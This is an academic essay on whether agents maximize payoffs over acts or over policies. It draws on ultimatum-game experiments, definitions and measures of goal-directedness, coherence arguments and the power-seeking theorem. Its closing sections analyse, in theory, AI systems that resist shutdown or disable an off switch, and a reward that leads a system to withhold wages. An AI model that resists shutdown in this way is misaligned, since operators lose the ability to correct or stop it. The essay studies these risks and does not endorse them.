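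Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, got a very different result. They point out that Yamagishi's first experiment asked responders to decide in advance how they would answer various offers, the second presented only unfair offers, and the third fixed the number of unfair offers beforehand. Participants may have doubted that their choices affected a real proposer, so Buskens and colleagues had people play each other directly, in ten sessions of 14 to 18 participants. Each participant played 48 games, in alternating blocks of ultimatum and impunity games, and partners changed randomly. Proposers could offer only an even split or an 80:20 split in their own favour. They didn't know which game they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both.

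Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but only 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anger simply overrides self-interest. Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that earlier experimenters found few rejections in the impunity game because they hadn't used the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and also found few rejections.

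We can't say from these studies how common private rejection is. The estimates run from 6.5% to about 45%, and the highest comes from only fifteen people. But even if we dismiss every rejection in the impunity game as a slip, responders' behavior in the ultimatum game contradicts on-the-spot payoff maximization, the claim that people choose whichever act pays them the most money at the moment of choice. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, proposers learned only their total score, after all 48 games, so a responder who rejected an offer in the ultimatum game couldn't teach the proposer anything or build a reputation for toughness. Responders still rejected offers a third of the time, giving up 20% of the sum when they did.

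The payoff-restricted reading of policy-level maximization is instead a claim about a person's average payoff over all her dealings. Suppose she often divides sums of 10 with other people, and in a share *v* of these dealings the proposer knows her policy. Proposers offer 5 to someone they know will reject unfair offers, and 2 to everyone else. If she always rejects unfair offers, she averages 5*v*, because she gets 5 when the proposer knows her policy and nothing when he doesn't. If she always accepts, she averages 2. Rejecting is the better policy when *v* is above 0.4, even though every rejection costs her 2. In the private impunity game, an experimenter would observe only dealings in which her policy loses money.

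She would do better still if she rejected unfair offers only when the proposer knew her. This selective policy averages 5*v* + 2(1 − *v*), which is 2(1 − *v*) more than she gets by always rejecting. If 90% of her dealings are visible, the advantage is only 0.2 per dealing, and the effort of telling the two kinds apart could easily outweigh that. If half of them are visible, the advantage is 1, and we should expect her to learn to tell them apart. So the payoff-restricted reading can allow for private rejection only if hidden dealings were rare or hard to recognize where the disposition developed.

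Policy-level maximization can more easily explain the low rejection rate that Buskens and colleagues found in the impunity game. A policy of rejecting unfair offers only when this hurts the proposer still gives him a reason to be fair, and it lets the responder keep the money when rejection wouldn't hurt him. If the true rate is closer to 30–40%, we also need to explain why so many people reject unfair offers even when this doesn't hurt the proposer.

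The economist Terence Burnham suggests that altruism in anonymous experiments comes from a psychology that evolved when people dealt with each other repeatedly and their reputations were always at stake. Koliofotis (2020), in *Applying evolutionary methods in economics*, finds this too vague, because we can't tell from a general picture of hunter-gatherer life which selection pressures shaped a particular trait. Two such pressures, being repaid later by the same partner and being watched by third parties, favour different behaviour. Even if we knew that people evolved to return favours, they might do so out of selfishness, altruism or a liking for fair outcomes. Koliofotis recommends models in which preferences evolve, because these can reduce the number of hypotheses to test. The evidence for Burnham's idea is mixed. In some experiments people behaved more cooperatively when there were pictures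 of eyes in the room, but in others the pictures had no effect.

Without independent evidence about the past, we could explain any costly act by saying that it paid when others were watching. But the models also require that people who reject unfair offers get better offers from those who know them, and that the difference is large enough to cover what they lose by rejecting offers in private. We can test this in a village or workplace where people know each other's records. If known rejecters there receive the same offers as everyone else, they lose money by rejecting offers in public too, and the benefits of a reputation can't explain their policy.

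## How can one tell at which level the maximizing takes place?

A policy is maximized only if some process, such as a person's own deliberation or the copying of successful people, would have produced a different policy if a different one had been better. Someone who rejects every unfair offer may earn more over the years than neighbours who accept them, even if she picked up the habit by chance. Her policy is then the most profitable one, but nothing has maximized it. We can look for a maximizing process by changing the payoffs, or how easily others can observe her choices, and seeing what changes in response and how soon.

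### Changing the payoffs

In the earlier population, half the members cooperate conditionally. They recognize each other 80% of the time and mistake a defector for a conditional cooperator 20% of the time, and conditional cooperation is the better policy. If we raise the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 1 to 2, defectors average 0.500 and conditional cooperators 0.433, so defecting becomes the better policy.

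What the conditional cooperators do next depends on why they were cooperating. If each weighs every act separately and values cooperating with its own kind at 0.6 payoff units, it defects in the next game, because exploiting one of its own kind now gains it 4/3 units. If each chose its policy for the payoff, it keeps cooperating until it next reviews that policy, then switches. If they inherited their policy, none of them ever changes, but each generation contains fewer conditional cooperators. If cooperation is a habit that nothing selects for or against, it stays as common as it was.

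We can also keep the payoffs the same and make defectors harder to spot. If they fool cooperators 30% of the time, defecting is likewise the better policy. But an agent that values keeping faith at 0.6 still has reason to cooperate. The chance that a partner who looks like one of its own kind really is one falls from 80% to 73%, so keeping faith is worth 0.44 to the agent on average, which is more than the 1/3 it gives up by cooperating.

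| Why the agent cooperates | Exploitation pays 2: next game | Exploitation pays 2: after a new round of choice or selection | Defectors harder to spot: after a new round of choice or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| It weighs each act and values keeping faith | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| It chose its policy for the payoff | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Selection favoured its policy | Cooperates | Cooperators dwindle | Cooperators dwindle |
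| It has a habit that nothing selects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The payoff-restricted reading is true of the agents in the second and third rows and false of the others. An agent that maximized material payoff with every act would never have cooperated. One agent can also fit two rows. In the models of evolving preferences, selection gives agents their values and the agents then evaluate each act by those values, so one maximizing process runs within a game and another over generations.

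An immediate change of behaviour doesn't always mean that the agent weighs each act. A policy can provide for changes in advance, for example by prescribing defection whenever exploitation yields more than 1.5. To rule this out, we need a case where maximizing over policies and maximizing over acts lead to opposite choices. Suppose exploitation yields 2 but everyone can read everyone else's policy without error. A conditional cooperator still gets 2/3 from its own kind and a defector still gets 1/3, so an agent that chose its policy for the payoff cooperates, however many changes it provided for. The agent that values keeping faith at 0.6 defects, because the 4/3 it can gain by defecting is more than 0.6.

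A failure to change is also hard to interpret unless the agent has learned about the new payoffs or selection has had time to work. The payoffs must also have changed enough to make a different policy better. If exploitation paid 1.1 instead of 1, defectors would average 0.410, and conditional cooperation would remain the better policy.

### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on this kind of test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs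 a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition for AI systems and calls it functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent selects its policy, which it can take into account, from those made afterwards. Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It goes where it intends with probability 3/4 and otherwise slips to the other square, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the left to 0.9 and give the mouse enough rounds to learn this, it should start heading left. If we make the same change for a single round without its knowledge, it will still head right and will probably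 miss the cheese.

The same method can separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. As long as the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is. If we deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, it should stop adapting, which would show that it valued its position only as a means.

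We can test this on the agent that keeps agreements by sending payments through a courier. We arrange that nobody will ever find out whether a payment arrived, that nothing else depends on its arrival, and that one courier is more reliable than another. If the agent switches to the more reliable courier, it values keeping the agreement for its own sake. If it stops caring which courier it uses, it was keeping agreements for the benefits they brought.

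Whether a system counts as an agent on this definition depends on where we draw its boundary. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but not the trained policy, which no longer changes. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This gives "the policy is maximized" a definite meaning for a conditional cooperator with an inherited policy. It means that the maximizing takes place in the larger system that includes the selection process, not in the cooperator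 alone.

A system can sometimes be described correctly at more than one level. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Described in detail, these are two agents, one aiming to predict accurately and the other aiming to take the highest-rated action. At a coarser level, they are one agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. But not every description is accurate, since an observer who models only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

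A system can meet the definition without maximizing, because it can adapt badly. If a cooperator started cooperating with known defectors because the payoff for exploitation had risen, it would have adapted its policy but not maximized anything we had named. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and aims, but only by assuming that every agent maximizes expected utility after every intervention, so the procedure can't test that assumption. To test it, we have to predict the direction of each change beforehand, as in the table.

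### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The score compares two predictions of that behaviour, one assuming that the system is pursuing a certain goal and the other that it acts at random.

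To get the first prediction, we need to know how a system pursuing the goal, perhaps imperfectly, would behave. Many policies achieve the same expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues pick the most random of these, the one with maximum entropy, because this requires no assumptions about the system except how well it does. In a single decision, this policy takes each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βu*), where *u* is the option's expected utility. The number *β* measures how reliably the system picks better options. When *β* is 0, the system chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it picks the best option more often.

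Let *π* be the system's actual policy and *π*_*β* the maximum-entropy policy for a given *β*. Let *s* stand for what the system observes, *a* for what it does, and *n* for the number of options. The score for a utility function *U* is

MEG_*U*(*π*) = max over *β* of E_*π*[ Σ ( log *π*_*β*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the system's decisions and E_*π* is the average when the system follows its actual policy. The name stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

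Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If *β* is log 2, then *e*^*β* is 2 and *e*^(−*β*) is 1/2, so the predicted chance of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability of its choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. If it chose by coin toss, the average would be log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

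The units of utility make no difference, since multiplying every utility by 2 just halves the best *β*. But it makes a great deal of difference which variables the utility function may depend on. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays 1/3 more than cooperating, so if utility is the payoff from each game, the score depends only on how often the agent defects. If utility can depend on the whole history, which includes the agent's own acts, we can use Shah's construction. These are the scores per game:

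| | Utility depends on the payoff from each game | Utility depends on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Cooperates only on Tuesdays** | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| **Cooperates conditionally; half its partners are of its own kind** | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 0 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, given a broad enough class of utility functions. They avoid this result by letting utility depend only on other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. But a narrow choice of variables may leave out what the system is pursuing. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

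The conditional cooperator scores 0 in the first column because we scored each act as a separate decision, even though its policy earns more than always defecting. Suppose instead that the agent chooses between just two policies, conditional cooperation and constant defection, and that players read each other without error. If half its partners are conditional cooperators, the agent averages 1/2 by cooperating conditionally and 1/3 by always defecting. It chooses the better policy, so it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Utility is the material payoff in both calculations, so the score rises from its minimum to its maximum only because the level of the decision changed.

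A score of 0.69 for one decision is weak evidence, because it means only that the goal makes the choice twice as likely as a coin toss would. If the agent adopts a policy once and follows it for ten thousand games, it has still chosen a policy only once. To get more evidence, we have to make it choose again in different conditions, as in the intervention test. If we change the payoffs or the observability ten times and the agent uses the better of the two policies each time, it scores 6.9, which means that the goal makes its choices about a thousand times as likely as coin tosses would. An agent scores 0 if it keeps the same policy throughout and that policy is better in five conditions and worse by the same margins in the other five.

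MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension to interventions for future work. They think it is needed because the present measure covers only the situations a system normally encounters. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different situations.

When we apply the measure to commitments, we also have to give its scores a sign. If every partner is of its own kind, the conditional cooperator always cooperates and so always takes the act with the lower payoff. It then scores 0.69 at the level of acts, because the measure counts a policy that reliably gets the worst result as no less goal-directed than one that reliably gets the best. An agent that always gave up money when it could would therefore seem strongly motivated by money. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign,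 though they don't do so themselves.

They tried the measure on a simulated traveller that has to reach a goal in a small grid without being blown off a cliff. They scored two kinds of utility function, the true reward, for which they had computed the traveller's policy, and a function that a neural network fitted to its behaviour. When the traveller acted at random a tenth of the time, the true reward scored 2.4 and the fitted function 26.1. In a second experiment, the traveller followed the best policy while they enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for the fitted function stayed between 32 and 36. With a large goal area, the traveller always went to the nearest part of it, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. The utility function that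 best predicts a policy may therefore differ from the one the policy was computed to maximize.

### Does simplicity settle the matter?

MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can also avoid trivial utility functions by penalizing complicated ones. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) take a related approach in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a *device*, by listing how it responds to each input, or as an *agent*, by stating a goal and assuming that the system pursues it fairly well. In their general scheme, a description *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra bit halves the weight. They then use Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

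They tested a simplified version in a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals and had equal weights. A device responded only to its last move and what was in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 different devices. Something that ran in circles for 25 steps came out as a device, while something that went straight to the magenta balloon came out as an agent, with odds of nearly a thousand to one. It still came out as an agent if it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, since no simple set of reactions would have got it there. Something that followed the walls came out as a device, though one might have said it wanted to avoid them. Random movement fitted both descriptions badly and came out as a device with probability 0.92.

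On this approach, we give no credit to a utility function that rewards whatever a policy prescribes, because writing it down requires writing down the policy, so its description is never shorter than the policy's. For example, the cooperator who values Tuesdays is no easier to describe than one who follows a rule about Tuesdays.

The conditional cooperator resembles Dennett's thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues regard as a borderline case. Each can be described by a rule or by a goal of about the same length. The thermostat's rule is "heat when it is cold" and its goal is "keep the room near this temperature". The cooperator's rule is "cooperate with your own kind" and its goal is "choose the most profitable policy". Over a wider range of games, the two descriptions would differ in length. If the agent's policy changes with the payoffs and with how easily others can read it, a list of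 its responses keeps getting longer, while the description of its goal stays the same length.

Kenton and colleagues object that simplicity doesn't help when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because they are all short to describe. They add that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Both objections are good, and we can answer them only by collecting more varied behaviour. The agent description's advantage in simplicity is also limited if we ignore computing time. A list of responses can be replaced by a program that contains the goal and a general method for pursuing goals, and this "device" is longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of the method. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well, and they acknowledge that their probabilities are subjective and depend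 on what the observer already knows.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) present a more serious difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if we know the agent's complete policy, every reward function is compatible with it, because for each one there is a planner that would produce that policy. So we can't work out what the agent wants without assuming something about how it plans.

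One would expect simplicity to exclude the silly combinations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours them. They describe three:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each act that the policy prescribes, and its planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for each of those acts, and its planner picks the act with the *lowest* immediate reward.

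A short program can build any of these from the policy, and another can recover the policy from any combination that fits it, by running the planner on the reward function. So no combination that fits can be much simpler than the policy, and these three are only slightly more complicated. A sensible account of a real person is probably much more complicated. It might say that she wants to keep her word but exaggerates small risks, and it would have to specify how much she exaggerates each one. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last point, but the history of attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality supports it.

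We also can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something and plans well from one that wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it, because the two descriptions differ by two minus signs. Penalizing slow computation doesn't help either.

These results don't conflict with those of Orseau and colleagues, who assumed that an agent pursues its goal fairly well and asked only whether the goal was a useful description. That assumption restricts the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann say we must. They call such restrictions "normative assumptions" and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want.

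The intervention test has the same ambiguity. How an agent would respond to each change in the payoffs is already part of its complete policy, so even a full set of experiments can't rule out any reward function. The claim in the first row of the table, that the agent *values* keeping faith at 0.6, therefore has content only if we assume that the agent tends to choose what it values. But the payoff-restricted reading, which covers the second and third rows, is false if policies don't follow the payoff we have named and measured, whatever the agents want.

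### Is the goal in the system or in the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

One of their reasons is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. To find out, we could swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. Similarly, an agent with a commitment might value keeping agreements, keeping agreements with its own kind, or keeping them when the stakes are below 0.6. This is a real problem, but it resembles the problem of deciding what counts as the same option,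 and we can handle it the same way, by testing only the distinctions that would lead to different behaviour in the cases we want to predict.

Some of their other examples are less convincing. They imagine a grid with no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese. Random wandering is then optimal, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But the measure gives every policy in that grid a score of 0. That seems right, because nothing the mouse does there could be evidence that it is after cheese.

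Their point about other agents matters more here. The measure applies to a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically, whereas a commitment benefits an agent because others respond to it. The calculation that gave the conditional cooperator 0.69 assumed a fixed reaction from the partners to each policy, so it left out partners who are also adapting.

If both sides adapt, we have to find an equilibrium between them. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. There may also be many equilibria, as Kalai and colleagues found for commitment devices, and the score then depends on which one we assume.

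They grant that one could accept their criticisms and still use such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. That is most of what a test of policy-level maximization needs. An observer chooses the payoff, the decision and the variables, but once those are fixed, the observer does not determine whether the agent's policy changes when the payoffs change.

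### Looking inside

Another reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to examine how an agent reaches its decisions. In their own example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same act. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when the estimate is high or when it is low.

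This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else, and a brain has no labels. We could also show Alice Bob's cards and see what she does, but we can draw a conclusion from that only if we assume she still wants the same thing and plans sensibly.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal evidence will reveal goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a goal may depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against using internal evidence in general, because raw weights are among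 the hardest things to interpret. Xu and Rivera, whose work they criticize, used internal activity instead. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain activity tracked progress through a task rather than the goal itself. An investigator searching only for a representation of the goal would have missed this activity.

For the conditional cooperator, the evidence to look for would depend on the level. An agent that weighs each act should have some internal quantity that rises with the gain from defecting, and changing that quantity should change the act. An agent that chose its policy for the payoff should compare whole policies when it reviews them, but needn't calculate any payoffs during a game. If selection produced the policy, the agent may contain nothing but the rule, so the evidence has to come from the process that produced it. We can repeat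 an AI system's training with different payoffs and see whether a different policy results. Nobody can rerun human evolution, so for inherited human dispositions we have to compare populations that have lived under different conditions.

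## Which restrictions on utility functions yield forecasts about AI systems?

Nobody can run such experiments on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so people trying to forecast how advanced systems will behave have looked for arguments that apply to any capable agent. According to the best known of these, *coherence arguments*, if we can't represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, others can get it to give up things it values for nothing. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should end up maximizing expected utility. But Shah's construction fits a utility function to any policy, so this conclusion doesn't help us predict what the agent will do unless we also limit what its utility can depend on.

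### Trading in a circle

Suppose an AI system will pay one cent to swap an apple for a cherry, a cherry for a banana, or a banana for an apple. It starts with an apple and 100 cents, accepts all three swaps, and ends with an apple and 97 cents.

If an agent's utility depends on the whole history, it may have wanted to make those three swaps. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares this to paying for a flight to Paris and then for a flight home. The traveller is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated her.

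Now suppose that the system cares only about what it ends up holding, and that it expects each offer to be the last. Accepting the first swap shows that it prefers a cherry and 99 cents to an apple and 100 cents. Accepting the second shows that it prefers a banana and 98 cents to a cherry and 99 cents, and accepting the third shows that it prefers an apple and 97 cents to a banana and 98 cents. So it must prefer an apple and 97 cents to an apple and 100 cents.

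This is still not a contradiction, because the system might like having less money. AI Impacts mention that a system could respond to its losses by concluding that losing money is good. We can test this by offering it three cents for nothing when it has an apple and 97 cents. If it prefers to take them, no utility function over its final holdings fits all its choices.

### Histories, states and resources

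Letting utility depend on whole histories needs no justification, because it assumes nothing about what the system cares about. But it also means that no single policy can conflict with expected-utility theory. Fernandez grants Shah this point and adds that knowing a twitching robot maximizes some such function doesn't help predict its next twitch.

A utility function over histories yields forecasts if we specify it in advance. Suppose a system's utility is its profit if it never disables its off switch and 0 if it does. As long as it can make some profit with the switch working, we should expect it to leave the switch alone, however much money it could make by disabling it.

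If utility depends only on *the state of the world at some later time*, the system must be indifferent between any two routes to the same state. It won't give up anything to keep a promise if the world ends up the same either way. We would have some reason to assume this kind of utility function if developers trained the system only on results, for instance by scoring its programs on whether they work, regardless of how it wrote them. We should then expect it to switch methods whenever another method leads to a better result.

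How much the restriction excludes depends on what we count as part of the state. If the world contains a complete log of what the system has done, different routes never lead to the same state, so the restriction excludes very little. Shah also objects that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't express everything people care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have such a function.

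A narrower assumption is that utility rises with a measurable resource, such as money or computing time. On the payoff-restricted reading, utility depends on nothing else, which excludes any policy that leaves the system with less of the resource than it could have had. This reading would be reasonable for a system whose developers reward it for making money, or for one left after competition eliminated unprofitable systems.

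Resources can also get into a reward function by mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. A firm that needs money to pay its staff might reward a system for the balance in the firm's account. We should then expect the system to put off paying wages.

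The fruit trades require only that more money is better when everything else is equal. In a discussion of Shah's essay, one critic pointed out that even a bacterium must use limited resources efficiently. A theorem about efficiency could therefore yield predictions about how it swims in search of food, and observation could refute them. Shah agreed that it is often obvious which resource matters to a particular system, but he objected to arguments that assume only that an AI system is intelligent.

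### Does training make outcomes matter?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, called the argument of Shah's essay broadly correct in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, which he published on 11 February 2019, when the essay was still recent. A much later comment under the essay uses the fruit trades example to defend coherence arguments. Other participants attribute the comment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah had linked to as the best explanation of the view he was criticizing. Their replies mention reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that only got its name in late 2024, so they date from then or later.

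According to this comment, almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will select against strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection did the same, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want. This holds even though some utility function over histories would favour such strategies.

Another commenter replies that this adds the premise that outcomes are what matter to the agent. One can argue from that premise that a very competent agent will behave dangerously, but without it the agent might very competently satisfy any odd desire, such as a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. The commenter accepts that training on outcomes may make the premise true, but wants people to argue for it openly. Part of the disagreement is over whether to call the claim about training a coherence argument.

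We can check whether a training process grades outcomes. Suppose a grader scores the fruit trader by its final balance. Each trip round the circle costs the trader three cents, so training favours traders that refuse to go round. If the grader instead gives a point for every completed swap, training favours traders that go round as often as possible. Both traders maximize some utility function, so we have to base our forecast on what the grader scored.

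To show how much depends on the premise, one participant imagines a play stock market for a class of teenagers. They don't care how much play money they end the lesson with and just want share prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69, so anyone who did want play money could easily profit from them. Another participant answers that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people who trade consistently. Markets therefore push towards coherence even if nobody in them wants to be coherent.

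Suppose each share pays 50 at the end of the lesson and a pupil has 690 in play money. He can hold the price at 69 by buying every share on offer until his money runs out after ten, and the sellers gain 19 on each. If somebody in the class wants play money, we can predict that the price will fall back to about 50. But the pupil hasn't changed, and he would start again if the teacher gave him another 690. We should expect similar pressure on an AI system that has to fund itself from its earnings, but not on one whose operator covers its losses.

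### Pressure on a system's own preferences

Grace thinks coherence matters even if it rules out no behaviour, because it can make some behaviours more likely than others. An observer may be able to make sense of everything a system does even if the system's actual preferences conflict.

In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. The assistant may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competitors that avoid the mistake have an advantage.

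Grace also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second one to drive off eventually.

Grace predicts that a system that becomes more coherent will end up much as it was before, but less conflicted. If it is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, so it has some empirical content. Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

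AI Impacts lists conditions under which a possible loss would lead an agent to change itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to matter and has to motivate the agent to become coherent. The fruit trader might ignore a loss of three cents a day, but if it trades round the circle a thousand times an hour, it loses $30 an hour.

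Even then, the system could adopt a simple fix, such as never taking back a kind of fruit it has already given up. Starting with an apple, it would pay to trade for a cherry and then for a banana, but would refuse to trade back to an apple. It could lose no more than two cents, but it still wouldn't have a consistent ranking of the three fruits. So pressure to avoid losses may produce a rule for one situation instead of a utility function that covers all situations.

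Shah replied to Grace that he accepts the argument for systems that already care about something. He had denied only that being intelligent means a system must care about something.

Ngo's more basic objection to Grace is that we need to know what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximizer before we ask how likely AI systems are to become one. If we define a system's preferences by its behaviour, any agent counts as a coherent maximizer. Grace appeals to preferences inside the system, but she identifies them roughly by whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, so Ngo thinks she is still relying on behaviour. He compares expected utility to a computer game character's health points, which might help a doctor decide whom to treat first but wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

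Ngo's objection holds for preferences that we infer from the behaviour we are trying to explain, but it is weaker if we have other evidence of those preferences. Suppose the assistant has chosen the cheaper of two equally good products in a hundred other purchases. We can then predict that it will cancel the evening membership once someone shows it the total cost, and we would be wrong if it didn't.

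In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley questions an earlier step of the argument. He denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms about preferences and isn't about exploitation. Thornley explains that people defend those axioms with separate "money-pump" arguments, which are meant to show that an agent who violates an axiom will accept trades that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about.

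Thornley argues mainly against *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a trader who likes money has no preference between an apple and a banana, and still has none when we add a penny to the apple. The trader isn't indifferent, because an indifferent trader would prefer the apple with the penny to the banana. It might swap an apple and a penny for a banana, then the banana for an apple, and so lose the penny.

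But the trader can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. This rule is part of the trader's policy, since the trader would have no objection to swapping the banana for the apple if it considered that swap alone. Its preferences are still incomplete. One reader of *there are no coherence theorems* replied that completeness seems reasonable and that the theorems are obviously about a kind of coherence. Completeness may be reasonable, but avoiding this loss doesn't require it, so assuming that an AI system has complete preferences requires another argument.

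### Counting reward functions

We can sometimes forecast what a system will do without knowing its utility function, if we assign probabilities to different functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues use this approach in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) to argue that most reward functions give a system reason to avoid shutdown.

Suppose an operator is about to switch a system off for good. The system can allow this, or it can prevent it and then stay in any one of three rooms. It cares only about which of these four end states it reaches. If no two are equally good, there are 24 ways to rank them. Being off comes first in six of these rankings, and in the other 18 the system does best by resisting. If all the rankings are equally likely, the chance that it resists is 3/4.

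Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes in which rewards depend on the state and the agent chooses optimally. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *γ* is the discount factor. E is the average over the reward functions we consider possible. Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Being off then has a power of 1/2. A place from which the system can step into any of the three rooms has a power of 3/4, because that is the average of the highest of three draws.

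These numbers depend on which reward functions we consider possible. If the developers are certain that they gave the system a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for each room, the probability that it resists is zero. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider the reward functions produced by swapping rewards between states. The reward of 1 could then go to any of the four states, and the system resists in three of those four cases.

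Turner and colleagues prove that if one choice offers a copy of all the options that another offers, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions at least as many versions of a distribution of reward functions favour the first choice as the second. This holds whatever distribution we start with. But the theorem only counts versions, so to get a forecast we also have to assume that training is about as likely to produce one version as another. They acknowledge that this may be false, since developers usually try to specify a good reward function.

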